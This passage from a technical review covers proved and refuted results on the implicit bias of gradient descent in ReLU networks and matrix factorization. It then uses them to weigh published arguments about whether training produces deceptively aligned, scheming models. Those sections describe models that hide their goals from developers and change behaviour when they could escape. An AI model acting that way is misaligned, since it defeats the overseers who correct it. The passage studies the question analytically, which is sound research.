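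This argument does not show that training reaches the smallest norm. No theorem guarantees this for squared error, although an explicit penalty on the squared weights encourages it. A similar result for classification requires the largest margin, but Lyu and Li proved only that training converges to a KKT point, which may not have the largest margin. The classification result's bound on the average ratio also approaches 0.71 instead of 1, because each extra layer needs two ReLUs to pass on both positive and negative values.

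The rank description works better for networks that multiply hidden values. *Understanding Deep Learning via Notions of Rank* extends the low-rank results for tensors to hierarchical tensor factorizations, which correspond to deep convolutional networks with polynomial activations. The proofs do not cover ReLUs. The definition of rank depends on the architecture, and in the hierarchical case low rank means that the network depends mostly on interactions between nearby parts of its input. Razin and his coauthors used this to design a penalty that improves convolutional networks on tasks that depend on distant parts of the input. They also found that predictors of very low tensor rank can fit standard image datasets, which suggests that a low-rank bias could suit natural images.

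### A single ReLU neuron

Vardi and Shamir (2020), in *Implicit Regularization in ReLU Networks with the Square Loss*, asked whether gradient flow minimizes any fixed function of the weights at all, whether or not it is a norm or a rank. They proved that it does not, even for a single neuron, ReLU(w·x), that starts at w = 0. (They set the slope of the ReLU at zero to 1, since otherwise the weights would never move.)

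Their construction uses three training examples:

| Input | Target |
|---|---|
| (3, −1, 0) | 16 |
| (4, 2, 0) | 18 |
| (0, γ, γ) | 0 |

Each γ ≥ 0 gives a different dataset. The weights (5, −1, s) fit all three examples exactly whenever s is zero or negative. The first two outputs are 16 and 18. On the third example, the input to the ReLU is γ(s − 1), which is at most zero, so the output is zero. The fit with the smallest norm is (5, −1, 0).

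Gradient flow first moves the weights in the direction (120, 20, 0), so the second weight becomes positive. If γ is above zero, the third example then has a positive output although its target is zero. To correct this, training lowers both the second and the third weight. Later the second weight falls toward −1, and the third example becomes inactive. From then on nothing changes the third weight, because the first two inputs have a zero in that position. Its final value therefore depends on how strongly the third example acted before it became inactive:

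| γ | Final third weight |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0 |
| 1 | Between −0.045 and −0.035 |
| 2 | Between −0.12 and −0.10 |
| 5 | Between −0.22 and −0.20 |

Even at γ = 5, the norm of the weights exceeds the smallest possible norm by only about 0.1 percent. But this small difference is enough to show that if gradient flow always ended at a perfect fit that minimizes some function R of the weights, R would have to be constant.

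1. All four end points fit all four datasets. Each of them must therefore minimize R among the weights (5, −1, s) with s ≤ 0, so R has the same value at all four.
2. Multiplying the targets by a positive number multiplies the end point by the same number, and rotating the inputs rotates the end point. For any nonzero weights p, R therefore does not change if we add a step perpendicular to p whose length is a certain fixed fraction of p's length.
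3. If p and q have the same length and are close together, one such step from each can lead to the same point. R is therefore equal at p and q. A chain of nearby points extends this to all weights of the same length.
4. Each step also makes the weights slightly longer, so R has the same value at a sequence of lengths that grows without limit. With the step from γ = 5, about 800 steps double the length. R also cannot be lower at a longer length than at a shorter one, because p minimizes R along the whole line of such steps. Every length in between must therefore have the same value too.

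R is then constant everywhere except possibly at zero. The same holds with more than three inputs, since we can fill the extra positions with zeros. Razin and Cohen's 2 × 2 problem excluded only norms and quasi-norms, and its weights could grow without bound. In this example, the weights converge to a finite perfect fit, and we can exclude every function R that varies away from zero.

The result depends on the flat part of the ReLU. If an activation always increases, as a Leaky ReLU does, fitting a target is the same as solving a linear equation in w. If gradient flow then reaches a perfect fit, it reaches the one closest to the starting point, as in a linear model.

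Even with the ReLU, the Euclidean norm remains a useful approximation. Vardi and Shamir proved that if gradient flow from zero reaches a perfect fit, the norm of that fit is at most twice the smallest possible, which is enough for standard generalization bounds. Let w* be the perfect fit with the smallest norm. On any active example, the error and the difference w·x − w*·x never have opposite signs, so the distance from w to w* cannot increase during training. That distance starts at ‖w*‖, so the final norm is at most 2‖w*‖ by the triangle inequality.

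They also studied a network with one hidden neuron, v·ReLU(w·x). When the starting weights are tiny, gradient flow keeps ‖w‖ and v almost equal, and R must again be constant among such balanced weights. This result relies on a numerical observation that, for γ = 5, the third entry of vw stays negative as the starting weight shrinks from 1 to 10⁻⁵.

These results do not rule out a tendency toward low rank on most datasets. As Timor and colleagues point out, networks of width one have no interesting ranks to compare, and a description that fails on special datasets may still work on ordinary ones. Vardi and Shamir suggested looking for approximate descriptions, or for functions that depend on the data in some simple way. Without the requirement of simplicity, we could always define a function that is 0 at the weights training reaches and 1 everywhere else.

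### One starting point and two datasets

Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2022), in *Limitation of Characterizing Implicit Regularization by Data-independent Functions*, found a shorter argument that does not need the ReLU. It also allows the function to depend on the starting point, as the distance from the initialization does in linear regression. Their model is a neuron with a sigmoid activation,

f(x) = a / (1 + e^(−wx)),

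with two trained weights, w and a. The first dataset has a single example, with input 1 and target 1. The second also has one example, with input 12.307 and target 1.4.

The perfect fits for each dataset form a curve in the plane of w and a. The curves a = 1 + e^(−w) and a = 1.4(1 + e^(−12.307w)) cross twice, near (0.08, 1.92) and (0.92, 1.40), and both crossing points fit both datasets.

Gradient flow now starts near (w, a) = (0.92, 2.87). On the second dataset, the input is so large that the sigmoid is almost exactly 1, and small changes in w have hardly any effect. Training lowers a and ends near (0.92, 1.40). On the first dataset, both weights affect the output, so both fall, and training ends near (0.08, 1.92).

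If training always chose the fit with the lowest value of some function G, then G would have to be lower at (0.08, 1.92) than at (0.92, 1.40) for the first dataset and higher for the second, which is impossible. G could have equal values at the two points, but then it would not explain the choice between them.

Zhang and colleagues generalized this into a recipe for building activation functions for which G must have the same value at infinitely many end points. In a second construction, many datasets lead from one start to the same end point, but their curves of perfect fits pass through it in different directions. If a smooth G is lowest at that point along every curve, its slope there must be zero. These constructions show that two datasets can lead to different fits even when each fit is perfect for both. Unlike Vardi and Shamir's theorem, they do not force G to be constant everywhere.

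### Connected and disconnected matrix entries

Bai and colleagues found that, in matrix completion, which description holds depends partly on whether the known entries are connected. Entries are connected when a chain of shared rows and columns links them all.

The smallest disconnected example is a version of the 2 × 2 problem in which only the two off-diagonal entries are known, and both are 1. They share neither a row nor a column. If the matrix is written as AB, where A has rows a₁ and a₂ and B has columns b₁ and b₂, gradient flow has to solve two separate problems, a₁·b₂ = 1 and a₂·b₁ = 1.

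From a vanishingly small random start, a₁ and b₂ approach the same unit vector, while a₂ and b₁ approach another unit vector in an unrelated direction. Both unknown entries therefore end at c, the cosine of the angle between the two directions. The singular values are 1 + c and 1 − c, so the nuclear norm is always 2, the smallest possible. The rank is 2 unless c is exactly 1 or −1, so random starts almost never lead to a rank-1 fit, even though one exists.

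Suppose the bottom right entry is also known. It shares a row with one off-diagonal entry and a column with the other, which makes the data connected:

| Known bottom right entry | Connected? | Expected result from tiny random starts |
|---|---|---|
| None | No | Smallest nuclear norm, usually rank 2 |
| ε, above 0 | Yes | The rank-1 fit, with 1/ε in the top left corner |
| 0 | Yes | No finite fit for about half the starts |

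Bai and colleagues' theory does not cover the last row, because it assumes that the known entries are nonzero and one entry in that case is 0. Every completion then has rank 2, so "lowest rank" does not distinguish between them. Bai and colleagues' theorem about how training leaves a stationary point also requires the matrix of remaining errors to have a unique largest singular value. At the start of training, both singular values are 1 when the entry is 0. When the entry is ε, they differ by ε, so as ε shrinks, training must start from smaller values to separate the two directions.

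Whether data are connected also depends on the factorization. In the 4 × 4 problem that refuted the nuclear-norm conjecture, the known entries form two disconnected groups if A and B are trained as separate matrices. Li, Luo and Lyu used the product UUᵀ, which joins the groups because the same numbers serve as rows and columns.

The equivalence with greedy low-rank learning can also fail when the data are disconnected. Bai and colleagues tested the matrix with rows (1, ?, 3), (?, 5, ?) and (3, ?, 9). Training first fits the four corners with a rank-1 matrix and then fits the 5 separately. The result has rank 2, although infinitely many rank-1 matrices fit the data. The greedy algorithm also reaches rank 2, but it fills the unknown positions with zeros, whereas gradient descent fills them with values that depend on the random start. The first rank-1 matrix is not a local minimum among rank-1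 matrices, so one of the conditions for the equivalence fails.

The evidence for the two halves of the connectivity rule is uneven. Bai and colleagues proved that gradient flow reaches the smallest nuclear norm when the data form separate, completely filled blocks, provided that the small-initialization limit exists and fits the data. For connected data, their theorem on lowest rank assumes that training reaches the best fit at each rank along the way, which comes close to assuming the conclusion. They have not proved that connectivity leads to these best fits, and leave that to future work. The remaining evidence comes from experiments, mostly on small matrices, including every pattern of known entries in a 3 × 3 matrix.

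### When the target matrix is noisy

Measurement errors can give a low-rank matrix full rank. In *Stability of Low-Rank Implicit Regularization in Perturbed Deep Matrix Factorization*, Wang and Chou (2026) studied gradient descent when every entry of the matrix is observed with added noise. They proved that training can still pass through a phase in which the product is close to a low-rank version of the noise-free matrix.

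Their measure of "effective rank" is the nuclear norm divided by the spectral norm, which differs from the entropy-based measure that Arora and colleagues used. A matrix with eigenvalues 10 and 5 has an effective rank of 1.5. Let E be the noise matrix, ‖E‖ its spectral norm, and λ₁ the largest eigenvalue of the noise-free matrix. During the phase of rank L, noise adds at most 2L‖E‖/λ₁ to the error in the effective rank. If L = 2, λ₁ = 10 and ‖E‖ = 0.2, this limit is 0.08. The bound also has an error term that is present without noise, which smaller starting weights can reduce.

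Noise also changes when the phase begins and ends, because it can shift each eigenvalue by up to ‖E‖, and larger eigenvalues emerge earlier. For example, suppose a two-factor model has eigenvalues 10, 5 and 1, starting weights of 0.01 on the diagonal of each factor, and a step size of 0.005. With error settings of 0.05 and 0.1, Wang and Chou's formulas guarantee a rank-2 phase from about step 584 to step 701. If noise of size 0.2 lowers the second eigenvalue to 4.8 and raises the third to 1.2, the guarantee covers a single step, step 599.

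The formulas give a conservative estimate of when the phase begins. Without noise, the second eigenvalue is within about 1 percent of its target by step 310, so the actual rank-2 phase is much longer than the guaranteed one. The phase persists with this amount of noise, but it is temporary. If training continues, the product also fits the noise, except that negative eigenvalues become zero. All the entries are known, so the theorem does not address which of several perfect fits gradient descent reaches.

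### ReLU regression with many inputs

One way to avoid Vardi and Shamir's worst case for ReLU networks is to assume that the inputs are nearly perpendicular, as random inputs in very high dimensions are. Lai, Wang and colleagues studied models with one or two ReLU neurons under this assumption in *How Does the ReLU Activation Affect the Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent* (2026). Only the neurons' incoming weights are trained, and the labels can be any numbers whose absolute values lie between two positive bounds. The analysis covers gradient descent with small but finite steps.

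Boursier and colleagues showed in 2022 that gradient flow reaches the smallest-norm solution when the inputs are exactly perpendicular. Lai and colleagues found that nearly perpendicular inputs lead to a different solution, at a distance of order √(n/S) from the smallest-norm one, where n is the number of examples and S is the average squared length of an input. If each of an input's d coordinates has variance 1, then S = d, and the distance is of order 0.01 for 100 examples with a million coordinates each. Lai and colleagues' theorem requires d to exceed a large constant times n², so it applies only when inputs have far more coordinates than there are examples.

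The ReLU again causes the difference. Once the set of active examples stops changing, each neuron behaves like a linear model on its active examples, but examples that were active earlier may already have moved its weights, as the third example does in Vardi and Shamir's construction. Lai and colleagues proved that the set of active examples settles quickly with high probability, which limits this effect.

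The two solutions, which they describe as very close, are close only in absolute distance. The smallest norm shrinks at the same rate as this distance. With nearly perpendicular inputs, fitting a fixed share of n labels of ordinary size takes weights with a norm of about √(n/S), so a distance of that order can be a substantial fraction of the solution's norm.

Lai and colleagues also say Vardi and Shamir showed that the implicit bias "does not exist in the worst-case". This is misleading if implicit bias means a tendency to reach some perfect fits and not others. In Vardi and Shamir's examples, gradient flow from zero reaches one definite fit for each dataset, but no single nonconstant function is minimized by that fit in every case.

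### The refuted claim in later papers

The nuclear-norm claim continued to appear as an established result after its refutation. Reviewing earlier work in 2022, Zhang, Xu and colleagues wrote that gradient descent on deep matrix factorizations "induces nuclear norm minimization of the learned matrix". They cited three papers for this, but one of them, *Implicit Regularization in Deep Matrix Factorization*, had argued against that description. Later in the review, they cited Razin and Cohen's proof that norms cannot describe the bias in some matrix completion problems. Timor and colleagues wrote the same year that Li, Luo and Lyu had formally refuted the conjecture.

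The claim is easy to repeat because it is true under certain conditions, such as commuting measurement matrices, but it is false when stated without those conditions.

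## 2022–2026: inductive-bias claims in arguments about deceptive models

An AI model may behave well in training because it has the goals its developers intended. It may instead have other goals and behave well so that developers don't change it before it can pursue them. Researchers call the second kind of model deceptively aligned, or a schemer. Both kinds fit the training data equally well, so an argument that training produces one rather than the other needs a claim about which solutions training tends to find. Schmidt Sciences, a research funder, calls this underspecification.

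Hubinger (2022), in *How likely is deceptive alignment?*, uses the example of networks trained to distinguish blue shapes of one form from red shapes of another. Either colour or form alone is enough to separate the classes perfectly, but when the colours are swapped, the networks consistently classify by colour. Hubinger asks whether training similarly favours some goals over others.

The usual term in this debate is inductive bias. *Scheming AIs* (Carlsmith, 2023) defines it roughly as whatever, apart from the data, makes a learning process favour one solution over another. It is broader than implicit bias because it includes the effect of the architecture.

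### Two pictures of training

Hubinger considers deceptive alignment the default outcome of machine learning and argues for this under two different assumptions.

One assumption is that the result of training depends on the path it takes. Early in training, a model might pick up a rough substitute for the intended goal, such as heading for the right edge of a video game level because the coin is always there. Later it learns how its own training works. Gradient descent could then correct the goal bit by bit, but Hubinger thinks making the existing goal long-term would be a shorter change. A model with a long-term goal has a reason to do whatever training rewards in the meantime. As evidence of path dependence, he cites copies of the language model BERT that generalized very differently after fine-tuning on the same data.

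The other assumption is that training ends at the simplest model that fits the data, whatever the path. Hubinger divides a model into its knowledge of the world, a planning procedure and a goal. Honest and deceptive models need the same knowledge and planning ability, so they differ only in how much code it takes to write down the goal. An honest model has to encode the intended goal or a reliable pointer to it, while a deceptive model can have the simplest possible long-term goal. The deceptive model is slower because it has to work out each time that it should behave well, but Hubinger expects simplicity to outweigh speed. He cites an experiment on translation models in which the smallest networks that fitted the training data had the worst test loss.

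The proved cases include examples of both assumptions. The limit direction of a linear classifier does not depend on where training starts, but it does for Vardi, Shamir and Srebro's two-neuron network. If simplicity is a fixed function of the weights, "training finds the simplest fit" cannot be an exact law, because Vardi and Shamir ruled out every nontrivial function of this kind even for a single ReLU neuron. The claim could still be approximately true, just as training that neuron approximately favors a small norm.

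### Counting possible goals

Another argument, based on counting, is that schemers outnumber the other models that fit, because almost any long-term goal could motivate scheming, whereas few other goals lead to high reward. Carlsmith doubts that this alone makes schemers likely, because training may favour some kinds of model over others. For example, if there were 2¹⁰⁰ scheming goals for every other goal, and each step of gradient descent could halve the options, 100 extra steps would be enough to overcome the difference. He gives more weight to a "hazy" version, in which the many ways to become a schemer justify taking the possibility seriously unless there is a strong reason to dismiss it. He puts the probability of scheming at about 25 percent for a goal-directed model that is somewhat better than human level, understands its situation and is trained with standard methods.

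In *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom*, Belrose and Pope (2024) object that the counting argument for deceptive models would also predict that neural networks never generalize. Their example is a network that learns to add two numbers of up to four digits from 992 examples. There are 100 million possible pairs and 19,999 possible sums, so 19,999^99,999,008 functions fit the training examples perfectly. Almost all of them give wrong answers for nearly every other pair, yet trained networks do generalize to new pairs.

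The minimum-norm theorem supports this objection, since it singles out one of infinitely many perfect fits.

In the comments on Belrose and Pope's essay, Hubinger and John Wentworth defended a corrected count that favors simpler functions, because more settings of a network's weights produce them. Such a count can predict that networks generalize, so the addition example does not refute it. It also turns the counting argument into a claim about simplicity. Another commenter called the counting and simplicity arguments "two sides of the same coin", since a shorter description leaves more bits free to take any value.

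*Counting arguments in AI safety* (2026) gives the general form of the argument, which applies only when there is no strong reason to expect the rarer outcome. An implicit bias toward that outcome would be such a reason, so counting outcomes cannot replace studying the bias.

Successful generalization does not show that a model is honest either, because a schemer would also add new numbers correctly if it expected a wrong answer to count against it. Early matrix-sensing experiments similarly could not distinguish a preference for low rank from a preference for a small nuclear norm.

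### How large are the effects of simplicity and speed?

Carlsmith tried to estimate how many parameters a simpler goal would save in a model with a trillion of them. If one percent of the parameters represent 10,000 concepts as complex as honesty, each concept takes about a million parameters. A schemer that left honesty out of its goal would therefore save at most a millionth of the total.

The real saving is probably smaller, because a schemer also has to understand honesty to appear honest. The schemer saves only the difference between pointing to one known concept and pointing to another. A pointer to any of 2⁵⁰ concepts needs no more than 50 bits, or 50 parameters at one bit each.

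To estimate how much scheming slows a model, Carlsmith supposes that a schemer uses 10 of 10,000 serial steps to work out that it should behave well. This is 0.1 percent of its compute, a thousand times the larger estimate of the share of parameters saved. He concludes that speed probably outweighs simplicity but that both effects may be too small to matter.

Comparing the two percentages requires a way to convert between parameters and compute, which Carlsmith does not have. Definitions of speed and simplicity also vary. Hubinger treats a preference for speed as favoring the smallest network that fits the data, while Carlsmith mostly measures simplicity by the number of parameters an algorithm uses. On Carlsmith's definition, the translation experiment might count against a preference for simplicity instead of one for speed.

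If simplicity means program length, the result depends on the programming language. Changing the language could easily alter the difference in length between two programs by more than fifty bits, which is about six characters of text.

Carlsmith also distinguishes two ways simplicity or speed could affect training. A simpler goal might free parameters that the model can use to get more reward, or training might favor simpler models even when the reward is equal. Only the second is an implicit bias. If schemers' slower reasoning lowers their reward, the training objective itself already disfavors them.

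Belrose and Pope believe that the known biases of neural networks count against scheming, and put its probability at perhaps 0.1 percent or less. They give two main reasons:

- Deep networks behave like ensembles of shallower ones, which would find long chains of reasoning hard to carry out.
- Networks prefer low-frequency functions, whose outputs change little when the input changes a little. A schemer has to change its behaviour sharply when subtle cues show that it could escape.

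Their essay leaves the details of these reasons for later, though Pope has compiled a roundup of 16 papers on the biases of stochastic gradient descent. The low-frequency argument depends on what counts as a small change in the input. Adding "not" to an instruction barely changes the text, but it should greatly change an honest model's behaviour.

The theorem on linear convolutional networks does not support the low-frequency claim. Its penalty favours classifiers built from few frequencies, whether high or low. These are the frequencies of the weights, not a measure of how sharply the output changes with the input.

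### Does gradient descent act like random sampling?

Carlsmith cites one theorem in support of a simplicity bias, the Levin bound, although he says he has not investigated it in depth. If we draw a network's weights at random, the probability that it computes a function f is at most a constant times 2^(−K(f)), where K(f) is the length of the shortest program for f. This makes complex functions unlikely, but it does not guarantee that a particular simple function is likely. Carlsmith worries that the bound may be nearly empty, because it seems to hold for any distribution over the weights. He finds experiments that use practical measures of simplicity more informative.

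The bound also does not cover gradient descent, so Hubinger relies on experiments by Mingard and colleagues. They found that gradient descent reaches a given function with a probability similar to that of finding it by drawing starting weights at random and keeping only the draws that fit the data.

For the linear model x₁ + 2x₂ = 5 with squared error, gradient descent and random sampling give exactly the same distribution along the line of perfect fits, centred on (1, 2), if both weights start as independent Gaussians with mean zero and the same variance.

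For matrix factorization, random sampling and gradient descent can produce completely different solutions. Suppose the entries of U are independent Gaussians with mean zero and standard deviation s. The probability density of U is proportional to e^(−‖U‖²/(2s²)), and ‖U‖² is the trace of UUᵀ, which equals its nuclear norm. When s is tiny, almost all the draws that fit the data therefore have nearly the smallest possible nuclear norm. The 2017 conjecture predicted this behavior for gradient descent.

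In the 4 × 4 problem that refuted the conjecture, with R = 2, sampling would give a trace close to 8, while gradient flow approaches a matrix with trace 10 as the starting weights shrink. At s = 0.01, the density at the fit with trace 10 is e^10,000 times smaller than at the fit with trace 8. The similarity that Mingard and colleagues found may hold for the networks they tested, but it does not hold for gradient descent in general.

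### Comparison with a proved theorem

The table compares three of these claims with the maximum-margin theorem for linear classifiers, using the six parts that a complete theorem on implicit bias must include.

| Part | Maximum-margin theorem | Simplicity favours schemers | Speed disfavours schemers | Low-frequency bias disfavours schemers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model | Linear classifier | Separate knowledge, planning and goal | Feedforward network with 1,000 layers | Modern deep networks |
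| Loss | Logistic, on separable data | Any task that requires understanding the intended goal | Reward in training | Not specified |
| Optimizer | Gradient descent with a small constant step | Gradient descent, no settings given | Stochastic gradient descent, no settings given | Stochastic gradient descent, no settings given |
| Initialization | Any | Assumed not to matter | Not specified | Not specified |
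| Limit taken | Training time to infinity | Unlimited training on difficult cases | None | None |
| Quantity selected | Largest Euclidean margin | Shortest description of the goal | Least extra reasoning | Low frequency, not measured for schemers |

The missing optimizer settings and initialization could matter, because the choice of optimizer affects which solution training finds even for linear classifiers, and the size of the starting weights affects it in matrix factorization.

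Even the model in the simplicity argument is disputed. Belrose and Pope deny that a network has a separate slot for its goal. They think it learns many habits that depend on context, and that people summarise the resulting behaviour as a goal. Hubinger himself doubts that real models will divide neatly into three parts, but he expects conclusions from the simplified picture to carry over to them.

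Even a full theorem about margins would not establish what goals a trained network has. If an honest classifier and a deceptive one give exactly the same outputs on all the training examples, their normalized margins can differ only if their weights have different norms. Margin maximization would then favour the network with the smaller norm, and none of these papers calculates which one that would be. The existing theorems for deep networks also guarantee only a KKT point and do not cover standard transformers. A network's goals also cannot be inferred from the rank of its weight matrices.

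### Models that do not fit perfectly

Theorems on implicit bias usually describe training that reaches a perfect fit or runs forever. In *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations*, Mallen and Shlegeris (2025) do not expect the training of advanced AI systems to do either. They point out that many current models finish reinforcement learning without trying some tricks that would have earned more reward.

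They therefore consider both how strongly training selects for the behaviour a motivation produces and a set of "implicit priors", which include simplicity, speed, the number of possible goals and habits from imitating human text. Reward-seekers, schemers with a long-term goal that requires power, and models with a mixture of narrower drives could all behave equally successfully. In their account, simplicity may favour reward-seekers and schemers over the mixture, while speed favours the mixture.

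This is a more realistic description of training, but it is further from a theorem because there is no agreement on the sizes of the priors. A comment on the same post objects that counting arguments are invalid unless they use the actual prior of neural networks. A follow-up, *Clarifying the role of the behavioral selection model*, adds that the model leaves out an AI's own reflection, which might change its motivations and could be the main influence on them.

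### Evidence without a theorem

A claim about training can be useful without a proof. Researchers saw that gradient descent on factorized matrices tends toward low rank before they could explain why, and that observation still held after the nuclear-norm conjecture was refuted. Someone who expected a nearly low-rank result from a typical matrix completion problem with small starting weights would usually have been right, even though no exact law covered every case. Similarly, neural networks usually generalize, which is good evidence that training does not choose uniformly among all functions that fit the data.

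The evidence for low rank was strong because researchers could measure the rank of the trained matrices. They also tested problems where low rank and a small nuclear norm led to different answers. The evidence about deception is less direct, since it comes mostly from networks that do arithmetic, translate or classify text.

A video game experiment, which commenters discussed under Belrose and Pope's essay, comes closer to testing goals. Langosco and colleagues (2023) trained an agent to collect a coin that was always at the right edge of the level, and the agent learned to go right instead of seeking the coin. Placing the coin at random in only a couple of percent of the training levels corrected this. Many strange rules would also have fit those levels, so the result suggests that a little varied data can be enough to select the intended goal.

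However, that agent was far too simple to scheme. Its wrong goal lowered its reward as soon as the coin moved, so training could correct the goal. A schemer would collect the coin wherever it was during training, so varying the levels would not expose it in the same way.

The UK AI Security Institute treats the link between inductive bias and deception as an open question. In its research agenda, *Learning Theory*, it asks which choices of optimizer or architecture most strongly bias training toward helpful or deceptive behaviour, and it describes a "significant gap" between typical training setups and theoretical models of them. A direct test would need a training task that both an honest and a deceptive model can solve, and a reliable way to tell which one training produced.
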